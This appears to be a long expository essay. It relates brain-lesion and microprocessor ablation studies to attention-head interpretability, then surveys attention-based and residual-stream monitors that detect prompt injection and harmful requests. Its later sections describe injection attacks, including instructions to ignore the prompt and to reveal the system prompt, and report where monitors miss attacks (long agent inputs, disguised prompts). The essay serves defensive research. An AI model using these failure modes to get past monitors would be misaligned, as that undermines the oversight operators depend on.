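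But the figures come from a single network that handles every verb in the same way. In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan trained it under different conditions. For damage A, they removed 80% of its connections before training, which made it worse at detecting the combinations of sounds that mark an exception. For damage B, they kept all the connections but hid the regular ending 60% of the time during training, as if a child often failed to hear it.

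Damage B is therefore a problem with what the network learned from, not damage at a particular place. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005) describes in detail a 1995 simulation by David Plaut in which the damage is closer to a brain lesion. Plaut's network mapped the spellings of 40 words to their meanings, then the meanings to sounds. Extra "clean-up" units corrected rough meanings. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones, so they relied more on the clean-up. Cutting connections to the clean-up units for meaning mainly impaired concrete words, and cutting connections from the spelling units mainly impaired abstract ones. Two real patients show the same contrast. CAV could read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while PW could read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. Yet in the network, both kinds of word used both sets of connections.

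Bullinaria objects that many such demonstrations work only because the networks are tiny, so a single unit can matter enough to act as a module. When Bullinaria and Nick Chater used larger networks, the double dissociations disappeared and regular items always survived damage better than irregular ones. Avoiding this small-network effect could take tens or hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task requires. Bullinaria accepts Plaut's result but thinks the disagreement is about what counts as a module.

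This is a fair criticism of the early simulations, but it doesn't make the inference valid. Bullinaria also found that networks trained on abstract patterns instead of words could show a strong double dissociation between common irregular patterns and rare regular ones, even when the damage was spread across the whole network. How researchers choose cases adds to the problem. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with a single mechanism whose apparent double dissociations are the two ends of a bell curve. Neurologists who write up their most striking patients may be picking from those ends.

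Some double dissociations are weak for a simpler reason. Suppose one patient scores 90% on task 1 and 70% on task 2, and another scores 20% and 40%. The patients have different stronger tasks, but the first outscores the second on both, so the second may just have more of the same damage. In a convincing pair, each patient outscores the other on one task, as CAV and PW do. Even a convincing pair shows only that the two tasks depend on the system in different ways. Chater concluded that double dissociation is not, as a general principle, a reliable way to reveal cognitive structure, and that researchers have to judge each case on its merits.

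### Different parts, same function

A lesion may also have no visible effect because of degeneracy, meaning that different structures can perform the same function. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* (Sajid, Parr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of lifting a cup with either hand. The paper distinguishes this from redundancy, which would be using both hands when one is enough. Someone who injures one hand can still lift the cup, so testing the injuries one at a time would suggest that neither hand matters. Injuring both would do far more harm than the two separate injuries combined. Researchers found the same pattern when they removed GPT-2 Small's name movers together with their backups.

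Ptak and colleagues trace the idea of degeneracy in brain research to Gerald Edelman, who held that areas that can perform the same function could also have different functions under other conditions. An area that takes over for an injured one may have to stop doing something else, so the injury can impair a task that nobody tested.

How well the brain compensates also seems to depend on how fast the damage happens. According to Elimari and Lafargue, over 70% of stroke patients still have some impairment up to 11 years later, whereas 93% of patients have none within a year of surgery for a diffuse low-grade glioma, a slow-growing tumour. One such patient, PR, lost 200 cubic centimetres of tissue from the front of both hemispheres but still scored normally on standard tests of planning and control, and had above-average metacognition (the ability to judge one's own thinking).

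PR's case shows that the removed tissue wasn't needed by the time of the operation, but it doesn't show what the tissue did before the tumour. The tumour grew slowly, so these functions may have moved before the surgeon operated. Elimari and Lafargue therefore go too far when they argue that PR's outcome would be impossible if the functions were localized. Pruning during training raises the same problem, because the remaining heads can take on new functions as others disappear.

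### Damage that acts at a distance

Conversely, a lesion can impair a function that the lost tissue never performed, by disturbing tissue elsewhere. Wahlbom, Enander and colleagues (2019), in *Focal neocortical lesions impair distant neuronal information processing*, measured this in anaesthetized rats. They stimulated one digit of a forepaw with eight patterns of weak electrical pulses and recorded single neurons in the part of the cortex that receives touch signals. They then tested how well a classifier could identify the pattern from each neuron's activity. Finally, they used a light-activated dye to cause a small stroke, with its edge at least 3 millimetres from the recording site, and repeated the test.

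Across 22 neurons, the classifier's average score fell from 30.9% to 24.2%, where guessing would give about 6%. The score did not change significantly in control rats, which had the same procedure without the light. The neurons' average firing rate did not change after the stroke, so measuring only that rate would have missed the effect.

Wahlbom and colleagues conclude that even basic touch processing depends on widespread circuits. That is plausible, but they recorded the neurons within about half an hour of the stroke, and in 8 of the 12 experiments activity at the recording site had also dropped temporarily. Some of the loss may therefore reflect the immediate effects of the injury rather than the absence of the dead tissue's normal contribution. Zero ablation of a head is similarly ambiguous, because replacing its output with an abnormal value can itself disrupt the model. The neurons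 also kept nearly three-quarters of their advantage over guessing, so the result is compatible with considerable specialization.

A lesion's effects on distant parts of the brain are also hard to predict. In *Modeling the Impact of Lesions in the Human Brain*, Alstott, Breakspear and colleagues (2009) simulated lesions in a model of the brain's connections because the effects of a lesion depend sensitively, and often unpredictably, on its location.

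### Where localization holds up

Some functions do depend on a fairly specific part of the brain. A secretary known as JB had a tumour removed at 24, which left damage where the left temporal and parietal lobes meet. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory* (Paulesu, Shallice and colleagues, 2017) reports that JB could repeat only 3.4 spoken digits on average, while most adults manage about seven. Yet her speech and her long-term memory for words were almost normal. Her memory span for meaningful sounds was normal, and she got 90% of four-digit strings right when she saw them rather than heard them. The deficit lasted for the rest of her life, more than 40 years, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that any intact cortex can take over a lost function.

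In the usual model of verbal working memory, people keep a phone number in mind using a short-term store for speech sounds and silent rehearsal. Researchers scanned JB's brain while she picked out letters that rhyme with "B", a task that relies mainly on rehearsal. Broca's area, which supports rehearsal, was active, but the damaged region was not. Rehearsal could therefore work without the short-term store.

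This is good evidence for some modularity, although it comes from one patient. The function of the damaged region is less certain. Critics of the model think the region connects hearing speech with producing it and isn't a store. So Jackson's distinction applies even here, where the symptom is unusually specific and the location of the damage is clear.

The visual word form area, on the underside of the left hemisphere, is consistently active when people read. Writing is too recent for evolution to have produced a dedicated region, so the specialization must come from learning. Ptak and colleagues describe a study of people with different levels of literacy, in which learning to read gradually encroached on nearby areas that respond to faces. Training can evidently give a part a stable, specialized role that nothing assigned it beforehand, and a defender of attention heads would claim the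 same about heads.

But Benso, Chiorri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond modular and non-modular states*, stress that the area is a hub in wider circuits for language and attention. It would be wrong to conclude that reading happens only there. Scan activity alone also can't show that a region is necessary.

### What removing a part can establish

If stimulating a spot in a patient's brain before an operation briefly stops the patient from speaking, the surgeon will avoid cutting there. Sparing that spot doesn't guarantee that the patient will still be able to speak, because the operation may damage another site that speech requires. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* explains that the surgeon could be sure of preserving speech only by knowing every such site and sparing them all.

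Degeneracy makes it hard to list every site that contributes to a function, since some sites matter only when others are missing. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* belongs to a line of work that averages a part's effect over every order in which the parts could be removed. If either of two parts is enough for a task, removing one has no effect until the other is also removed, so each gets half the credit. But the number of combinations doubles with every part. The 26 heads of GPT-2 Small's name circuit have about 67 million combinations, so researchers would have to sample them.

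The rules that came out of the dispute apply to any system that people study by removing parts:

1. If removing a part reliably impairs a task, the task depended on that part or on something that the removal disturbed. Finding out which, and what the part contributes, takes further experiments.
2. If removing a part has no effect, it may still contribute. Researchers should also remove it together with the parts that could replace it, and test other tasks.
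3. An impairment doesn't identify the part that is missing, because damage to any necessary part can cause it.
4. A double dissociation with a different winner on each task shows that neither difficulty nor the amount of damage is the whole explanation. It doesn't show that each task has its own module.
5. The remaining parts may not behave as they did before, so researchers should measure them again after the removal.
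6. If the system had time to adapt, the result shows what the adapted system needs, which may differ from what the original one used.

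## Brain-wide recordings, the microprocessor test and the limits of the comparison

Nobody knows the brain's true organization, so nobody can check a theory based on brain lesions against it. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) avoided this problem by applying neuroscience methods to a computer chip, which engineers understand completely.

### The chip that ran three games

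The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed it under a microscope and mapped the connections between its 3,510 switching transistors accurately enough to run old games in simulation. Jonas and Kording treated Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as three behaviours of one animal. They forced one transistor at a time to stay on, then checked which games still drew their first picture.

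| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

*The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.*

Transistors form simple circuits, such as adders for binary digits, that any program can use, and a game fails if its opening instructions need a damaged circuit. A researcher who knew nothing about chips might wrongly conclude that each of the 186 transistors belongs to a particular game, and that one of them is "the Donkey Kong transistor". Suppose Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that subtracts before drawing its first picture. Breaking a transistor in the subtraction circuit would then stop only Donkey Kong. If the researchers had tested a fourth game that also subtracts that early, the same transistor would have been in the "two" row.

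The 1,565 transistors that seem to do nothing are no easier to interpret. Nobody could play the games in the simulation, so transistors that matter only when Mario jumps would be in this group. Forcing a transistor on also differs from removing it, because it may hold a wire at the wrong value and disturb other circuits that use the wire, much as zero ablation can give later layers an abnormal input.

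Recording from the chip was misleading too. Some transistors switched on much more often when the last pixel drawn had certain brightness levels, but Jonas and Kording knew that the five they presented weren't directly involved in setting the brightness. The correlation probably arose because both the brightness and the running code changed from one stage of the game to the next. This is encoding without use, meaning that a part's activity carries information that the system doesn't use that part to compute.

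The chip in this study is extremely modular, with separate circuits for storing bytes, doing arithmetic and decoding instructions, so the study shouldn't be cited as evidence against localization. The lesions didn't reveal these modules because starting a game uses so many of them. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as one sum.

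### Signals across the mouse brain

Researchers used to record from a few brain areas at a time, often choosing areas where they expected to find something. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration between research groups, instead recorded from 279 areas in 139 mice doing the same task (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025, *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*). A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. A correct turn earned water, and a wrong one led to a burst of noise and a pause.

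Using a decoder, which works like a probe on a language model, the researchers could determine from almost any area whether the mouse had just been right or wrong, and could read the speed of the wheel from 163 of the 201 areas in the main analysis. Other signals involved few neurons. Just before the wheel moved, the activity of 4% of neurons depended on which way the mouse was about to turn it. After the researchers controlled for the choice and other related variables, only 0.5% of neurons responded to which side the patch was on, and even in visual cortex that share never went much above 10%.

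The label on a signal can be misleading. Mice lick when they receive water, and after a reward, activity in many brain areas rose and fell about ten times a second, in a rhythm closely related to licking. Much of what looks like a reward signal may therefore be a movement signal.

In a companion study, *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025) looked for brain activity that reflected where the mouse expected the patch to appear. The patch appeared on one side 80% of the time for a few dozen trials, then mostly on the other side. On some trials it was invisible, and the mice still chose correctly 58.7% of the time by relying on recent experience. In 73 of 242 brain areas (30%), the researchers could decode this expectation from activity before the patch was due. About 12 areas would pass their significance threshold by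 chance. A stricter analysis that added brain imaging left 58 areas (24%). These ranged from areas involved in the first stages of vision to areas that control movement.

A mouse that expects the patch on the left might lean left, so the decoder could be picking up posture instead of expectation. Findling and colleagues could predict the expectation from video of the mouse's body in 38% of the sessions they checked. But neural activity also predicted the part of the expectation that the video couldn't, and the part that eye position couldn't. This is good evidence that the expectation itself is widespread in the brain. They think they undercounted the areas involved, because most areas had too few recordings.

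It is harder to show that all these areas help to make the decision. Meshulam and colleagues write that their data rule out a model in which only a limited set of brain systems produces a given behaviour. Recordings can't establish this, because an area might receive a copy of the choice without influencing it. They acknowledge that silencing areas thought to be involved in decisions has sometimes had little effect on behaviour. Either those areas weren't needed or other areas took over their role.

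Widespread signals also aren't uniform. Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues recorded more than 50,000 neurons in mice that licked left or right depending on the pitch of a tone (*Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas*, 2025). They predicted each neuron's activity from video of the mouse's face and paws. Movement signals appeared across the brain, but the video explained more of the variation in neural activity in the medulla, which helps control the face and tongue (17.6%), than in the midbrain (10.4%).

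The timing also differed. In a part of the cortex that plans licking, activity led the movement by about 9 milliseconds on average, while in the part that processes touch it lagged by about 13. Both areas encode movement, but the first may help cause it while the second may only register it. Timing also varied a lot within each area, where neurons that led the movement were mixed with neurons that followed it.

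A well-designed task can make such differences clearer. Khilkevich, Lohse and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making*, trained mice to keep still while they watched a moving pattern and to lick when it sped up. The lick involved at least half of all neurons. While the mice were still, small changes in the pattern's speed affected 5% to 45% of neurons in most areas but none in the nuclei that drive the mouth and tongue. This difference between areas would have been much harder to find if the mice had been free to move as they watched.

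### The case against localization

Noble, Curtiss and colleagues (2024), in *The tip of the iceberg*, call on researchers who study the human brain to embrace "anti-localizationism". They support it with three claims:

- Neural reuse: one area usually takes part in several kinds of mental activity.
- Degeneracy: different systems can support the same function.
- Contextualism: an area's behaviour depends on the state of the rest of the brain and on the person's surroundings.

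An attention head would fail the first three tests for a unit in much the same ways, by doing several jobs, sharing a job with other heads, or having effects that depend on the rest of the model.

The iceberg in the title refers to how standard analyses of brain scans can miss real effects, because they test each location separately and keep only those that pass a strict threshold. If a task changes activity in 1,000 places but only 50 of the changes are large enough to pass, the published map will show 50 isolated spots, and the next team will probably concentrate on those. Noble and colleagues recommend methods that analyse many locations together, which they report are more powerful and more reproducible.

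Their position is more moderate than the name suggests. They reject the idea that all parts of the brain are interchangeable, which Lashley's experiments on rats had seemed to support, and they expect specialized circuits for basic processes such as vision. They also credit localization with real insights into language and movement, and with some promise in planning surgery.

The iceberg argument shows that strict thresholds miss real signals, but those signals may not matter much. As the mouse recordings suggest, some of the other 950 places might only reflect fidgeting or receive a copy of a result computed elsewhere. A surgeon deciding where not to cut might therefore be better off using only the 50 places that pass the strict threshold.

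Some human abilities are also too separate from one another for a strong version of the view to be right. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) cites studies of people with damage confined to the brain's language areas. Their language is badly impaired, but they can largely still do arithmetic, reason and understand what other people believe.

Noble and colleagues also make the strong version hard to test. They say that even a regular link between an area and a function wouldn't undermine their view, because the "ground truth" might still not reduce to that area. It is unclear what evidence could count against this. Their advice to use methods that can detect widespread signals is sound either way.

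Researchers may also fail to localize something because they are looking for the wrong thing. *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping* (Ozkirli, Herzog and Jastrzębowska, 2025) gives the example of visual illusions. People who are easily fooled by one illusion aren't especially likely to be fooled by another, so "susceptibility to illusions" probably isn't a single process. Researchers nevertheless linked the strength of size illusions to the area of the primary visual cortex, and the finding didn't replicate. The failed replication doesn't show that the brain handles illusions in a distributed way, just as the lack of a Donkey Kong transistor doesn't show that the chip has no modules.

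### A language network inside language models

AlKhamissi and colleagues tested 18 language models with a method neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas. The method, called a "localizer", compares brain activity while people read sentences with activity while they read strings of made-up words. The researchers gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, all 12 words long, and looked for units that responded more strongly to the sentences. A unit here is one number in the residual stream after one layer. Llama-3-8B has 131,072 units, and the researchers called the most selective 1% its language network.

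In ten of the models, they ablated these units and compared the damage with that from ablating three random sets of the same size. Removing the most selective 0.125% of units had a large effect on grammar and language tests, while removing as many random units had very little. Llama-3.1-8B continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog" after losing random units, but with "of An O of An O of" after losing the same number of language units. The selected units also responded more strongly to sentences than to scrambled words, equations or computer code.

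The random sets are a weaker control than they seem. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) points out that some units have values up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and that the localizer may have found these outliers. If a model had five such outliers, a random 1% of its units would miss all five about 95% of the time. A better control would match the random units to the selected ones by activation size. The weaker responses to equations and code are evidence that the selected units are special in some way, but they don't show that losing the language-selective ones caused the damage.

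The study also lacks a task that the damage spared. A person with damaged language areas can still do sums, but AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units can't do anything it is asked in words. Because the damage disrupts every task, it is poor evidence that those units are specialized for language. Similar localizers were less successful for other abilities, finding units that mattered specifically for harder mathematics in three of ten models and for reasoning about other people's beliefs in four of ten.

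Two related studies show how much such results depend on the method. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), removing the 0.5% of units most responsive to grammar lowered performance on a grammar test by 5.34%, compared with 0.97% for random units. Removing 5% of units made the difference much less clear, with drops of 15.17% and 12.72%. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for neurons specific to Chinese or English in 17 models. Removing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but only five models showed a full double dissociation. The measure used to rank the neurons affected both the direction and the clarity of the result.

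None of this is direct evidence about attention heads, because every earlier head and MLP layer can contribute to the units in the language network. But researchers who ablate heads need the same controls. They should compare the results with those from ablating other heads whose outputs are about as large, include tasks that the ablation shouldn't affect, and try lesions of several sizes.

### How far the comparison holds for heads

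Anyone who studies a language model has huge advantages over someone who studies a brain.

| | Mouse brain | Chip | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can researchers repeat a run exactly? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can they record every part? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can they undo a removal? | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Do they know where each part begins and ends? | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Do they know what the parts do? | Partly | Yes | Partly |

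Findling and colleagues had to compare their results with artificial sequences of trials, because probes drift in the brain and can create false correlations. In a language model, researchers can avoid this problem by running the same prompt with and without a head, and know that the ablation caused every difference. The weights also stay fixed, so the model can't reorganize over months as a patient's brain can. Self-repair still happens within a run, but researchers can measure it.

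However, Jonas and Kording had all the same advantages with the chip, and their lesion experiments still led to a "Donkey Kong transistor". Better access solves measurement problems, but their difficulty was in interpreting the results, and the same difficulty applies to attention heads.

Transformer components may encode information they don't use even more often than neurons do. Whatever an early layer writes to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, so later heads can pick it up whether or not they use it. A monitor can use such a signal, but only while it remains reliable. A monitor that relied on a brightness-tuned transistor might work well in Space Invaders but fail in a game where different code runs during the bright scenes.

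Shared parts also make it hard to intervene on one task alone. Breaking an adder to stop Donkey Kong would stop every other program that adds, and removing a head that many tasks use would likewise disrupt all of them. But the adder has a single job that many programs need, unlike a polysemantic head, which has several. Counting the tasks that a head affects can't distinguish these two cases, so when circuits for unrelated tasks share heads, each head may still be doing one thing. The same objection applies to neural reuse, because a brain area that is active in many tasks may perform the same operation in all of them.

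The lesson about badly chosen tasks applies most directly to attention heads. Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads using repeated random tokens, which is close to the kind of experiment Jonas and Kording wanted, because the tokens remove grammar and meaning and leave little except copying. Deception may be a poor choice of task, as Donkey Kong was. It might require a model to recall the truth, keep track of what the person believes and choose its words, and there is no reason to expect one head to do all of that.

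Other findings about brains don't transfer to attention heads. Brain functions tend to cluster in space. In the thalamus, for example, Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues found that movement explained similar amounts of activity in neighbouring neurons. Heads have no neighbours in this sense. Swapping two heads in an ordinary attention layer, along with all their weights, doesn't change the layer's output, because that output is the sum of the heads' outputs. The percentages don't transfer either. Finding an expectation in a quarter of a mouse's brain areas doesn't help us estimate how many heads would carry a similar signal.

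Noble and colleagues also expect older mental functions to be easier to localize than newer ones, because the newer ones evolved partly by reusing existing tissue. A model that learns grammar, arithmetic and programming in one training run has no comparable history, although fine-tuning builds on earlier training.

The chip is an imperfect comparison too. Llama-3.1-8B has fewer heads than the chip has transistors, but each head has about a million weights of its own in its query and output matrices. That is large enough for a head to be a whole module, like the chip's arithmetic unit, or to contain pieces of several. Nobody assigned purposes to heads as the chip's designers did to its modules, so only experiments on language models can show whether a given head is one module or parts of several.

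## How well do monitors that read attention heads work?

An attention head that does several jobs, or shares a job with other heads, can still be a good place to read what a model is doing. The most thorough tests of this weaker claim concern prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will process. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a support ticket that contains an instruction to reveal the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). This injection is indirect because it arrives in outside material, whereas one written by the user would be direct. Attention patterns are a natural place to look for injections because they show how much each head draws on the trusted request and on the ticket.

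### From attention weights to a score

Attention Tracker, which Hung and colleagues introduced in 2025, reads attention at the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer. For each head $h$, it adds up the attention on the trusted instruction, $A_h(I)$, and the attention on the untrusted data, $A_h(D)$. The head's focus score is

$$F_h = \frac{A_h(I)}{A_h(I) + A_h(D)}.$$

A score of 1 means that the data gets none of this attention, and a score of 0 means that the instruction gets none. Attention on other tokens, such as the start-of-text marker, doesn't count. The monitor works as follows:

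1. Run the model on labelled prompts with and without injections. Keep each head whose average focus falls by more than four times the sum of its two standard deviations, $\mu_{\text{normal}} - \mu_{\text{injected}} > 4(\sigma_{\text{normal}} + \sigma_{\text{injected}})$.
2. On a new prompt, average $F_h$ over the heads that passed.
3. Flag the prompt if the average is below a threshold.

Suppose a head's focus averages 0.80 on normal prompts and 0.30 on injected ones, with standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.05. The drop of 0.50 exceeds 4 × 0.09 = 0.36, so the head passes. If the second standard deviation were 0.10, the head would fail because the drop would have to exceed 0.56. The table shows the score calculation for three heads that passed.

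| | Attention on instruction and data, ordinary ticket | Focus | Attention on instruction and data, ticket with an injection | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.40, 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.15, 0.35 | 0.3 |
| Head 2 | 0.27, 0.03 | 0.9 | 0.12, 0.18 | 0.4 |
| Head 3 | 0.14, 0.06 | 0.7 | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 0.8 | | 0.4 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the monitor would flag only the second ticket. It counts all three heads equally, however reliable each one is. The selection rule also drops any head whose attention moves towards the instruction during an attack.

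### Two tests from October 2026

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five ways of detecting injections from inside a model, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. For Attention Tracker, they selected 19 heads in Qwen and 12 in Gemma using only 30 normal sentences and 30 synthetic injections, each telling the model to ignore its instruction and output a particular word. They then scored 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts per model, and separated the attacks that the model obeyed from those it resisted.

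The results are AUROC values, where AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Two of the rival methods are probes on the residual stream. PIShield reads the last token of the prompt at one layer and was trained on prompts with and without injections. The exposure probe reads the stream just before the answer begins and was trained on agent transcripts to recognise when a tool result contains an injection.

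| | Qwen, obeyed | Qwen, resisted | Gemma, obeyed | Gemma, resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

Attention Tracker was the best of the five at detecting successful attacks on both models. It did not stand out on all attacks together, scoring 0.794 on Qwen and 0.707 on Gemma, compared with 0.793 and 0.935 for PIShield. Gupta and Tembey have a plausible explanation. To follow an injection, the model has to use the untrusted text when it forms its answer, and the focus score measures attention to that text at that moment. PIShield was trained only to detect whether an injection was present, and a blatant injection may be easy both to recognise and to resist.

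Wording could also explain some of the difference. The researchers replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that worked, and these versions all add similar phrases. The strengthened attacks make up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma and 53 of the 800 on Qwen. Yet the gap between obeyed and resisted attacks is about 0.25 in both models, so the replacements probably aren't the main cause of it.

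In the other test, Attention Tracker did much worse on agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps using tools. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tried it on five models with up to 9 billion parameters and four datasets:

- deepset has 662 short prompts.
- LLMail-Inject has 272 attack emails. For comparison, the researchers had a language model remove the attack from each one.
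- InjecAgent has 992 attacks that arrive through tools, but only 16 harmless examples.
- AgentDojo has realistic agent tasks, of which they used 51 examples from banking and workplace chat.

They also tested their own variant, AttnDA, which gives every head in the model a weight instead of averaging a few. They chose the heads or weights using either the original method's synthetic sentences or a training portion of the same dataset.

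| AUROC, average of five models | deepset | LLMail-Inject | InjecAgent | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker, synthetic sentences | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Attention Tracker, same dataset | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| AttnDA, synthetic sentences | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| AttnDA, same dataset | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Heads chosen on synthetic sentences transferred well to short prompts and emails, less well to tool use and hardly at all to AgentDojo. Results on AgentDojo ranged from 0.39 for Qwen2-1.5B to 0.83 for Gemma 2, and 51 examples are too few for a precise estimate. Kawasaki and Lee suspect that length is the problem. AgentDojo's tool outputs are long and structured, and in Llama-3-8B, the focus scores for harmless and attacked examples largely overlapped.

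Neither study tested whether a threshold transfers, since AUROC doesn't depend on one. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang et al., 2026) tested Attention Tracker with a preset threshold in eight areas, such as coding and shopping. It raised almost no false alarms on direct injections but missed between 49% and 95% of them, depending on the area. On indirect injections it missed between 1% and 49%, with false alarms on 1% to 15% of harmless inputs. The direct injections were mostly requests to break one of the system prompt's rules. These are very different from the "ignore your instruction" sentences used to choose the heads, so a better threshold might not have made the method work there. But error rates that vary this much suggest that each application needs its own threshold.

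### A few heads or many

The fairest comparison between averaging a few heads and learning from all of them is the one by Kawasaki and Lee, because both methods used the same training data. Leaving out a small correction, AttnDA gives head $h$ the weight

$$w_h = \frac{\mu_{\text{injected}} - \mu_{\text{normal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{injected}} + \sigma^2_{\text{normal}}}$$

and flags a prompt when $\sum_h w_h F_h$ is high. A head gets a large weight if its focus changes a lot and varies little, and the sign of the weight shows the direction of the change. When trained on the same dataset, Attention Tracker did slightly better on three of the four datasets, so a few heads are enough for simple cases. On AgentDojo, AttnDA won by 0.94 to 0.62.

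The weights for Qwen2-1.5B help explain why. On deepset and LLMail-Inject, nearly every head's focus on the instruction fell during an attack. On AgentDojo, it rose in 42% of heads, which together had 27% of the total squared weight. Attention Tracker's selection rule discards all of these heads. The heads that mattered on AgentDojo also differed from those that mattered on the other datasets. The cosine similarity between the AgentDojo weights and those for any other dataset was at most 0.17, while refitting the weights on resampled AgentDojo data gave a similarity of 0.80.

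AlignSentinel uses far more of the attention patterns. It measures how strongly every token of the untrusted input attends to every token of the trusted instruction, in every head and layer. A small neural network then uses these measurements to sort inputs into three classes: those that contradict the trusted instruction, those that contain harmless instructions that support it, and those with no relevant instruction. The second class is needed because untrusted input can contain legitimate instructions, as when a grammar tool tells the model to simplify a sentence. On their own benchmark, Jia and colleagues found average miss and false-alarm rates of 5% or less in all three models they tested.

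These results also held up fairly well on new material. When the researchers trained the network on four of the eight areas and tested it on the other four, it missed at most 2% of attacks on Qwen3-8B. On a separate benchmark, it missed at most 3% of the injections in tool outputs, but 4% to 16% of the cases where a user contradicted a rule in the system prompt.

AlignSentinel's huge lead over Attention Tracker is weaker evidence about heads than it seems, because the comparison mixes the benefit of more heads with that of much more relevant data. AlignSentinel's network learned from 1,600 labelled direct examples and 3,200 indirect ones in each area, while Attention Tracker chose its heads on its usual simple task.

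In *BASIS*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked how many heads a monitor needs to detect an injection and to predict whether the model will obey it. They computed essentially the same focus score for every head, then trained a linear probe for each task with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. In Qwen3-8B, the detection probe needed only about 10 heads, while the obedience probe typically used 100 to 300.

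In tests on four tasks, including translation and summarisation, BASIS and Attention Tracker both detected injections with a perfect AUROC of 1.000 on all six models. The presence score was much worse at predicting whether a model would obey an injection, with an AUROC of 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the dedicated probe. Predicting obedience helps avoid unnecessary blocking. In one task on Qwen3-8B, monitors that only looked for injections blocked nearly all the attacks that the model would have resisted anyway, along with any legitimate work in the same prompts. BASIS blocked at most 12% of those resisted attacks, and no more than 3.8% of all attacks both got past it and worked.

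The two head counts aren't directly comparable, because Qin and colleagues set the penalty 60 times higher for the first probe. But the first probe stayed at 1.000 over a wide range of penalties, while the second gradually lost accuracy as its penalty rose. Predicting obedience therefore does seem to take evidence from many more heads.

These results suggest that heads are useful places to take measurements, but not the unit a monitor should be built around. No short list of "injection heads" worked for every setting and question. Measuring heads separately is still useful because combining them too early can destroy the signal. If one head's focus falls from 0.8 to 0.6 while another's rises from 0.5 to 0.7, their average stays at 0.65, but a monitor that weights them separately can detect both changes. Many heads also carry overlapping information, so a selected list may be only one of many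 that would work. Similarly, editing randomly chosen heads can sometimes work as well as editing selected ones.

The monitor transferred worse to other datasets when it used correlations between heads than when it treated each head as a separate measurement. When Kawasaki and Lee let the classifier for Qwen2-1.5B use these correlations, its AUROC on AgentDojo rose from 0.88 to 0.92, but its average on the other three datasets fell from 0.84 to 0.62.

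### Probes on the residual stream

The main rival to a head-level monitor is a probe on the residual stream, and here there is evidence from a deployed system. In January 2026, Google DeepMind described probes that read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. According to Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, the findings informed monitors that Google now uses in versions of Gemini open to the public. (Some of their designs are called "attention probes", but these learn their own weighting of tokens in the residual stream and don't read the model's attention heads.)

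The researchers compared methods by a weighted error rate, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. Their chosen probe scored 2.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, scored 2.0%, and the cheaper Flash-Lite scored 3.7%. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models. Using the probe for the clear cases and passing the uncertain 8% to Flash gave the best results, although the error bars were wide.

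Long inputs were a problem for these probes too. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts, because the few harmful tokens hardly affected the average. The chosen probe takes the highest score from any ten consecutive tokens and missed only 3%. It still missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised, compared with 21% for Flash.

In Anthropic's 2025 study *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained linear probes to detect requests about biological weapons, using about 70,000 synthetic prompts. The better probes performed as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation. Using a probe as a first filter before a large classifier reduced computation more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. But nobody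 had yet tried to attack these probes directly, so the study doesn't establish how they would perform against a determined opponent.

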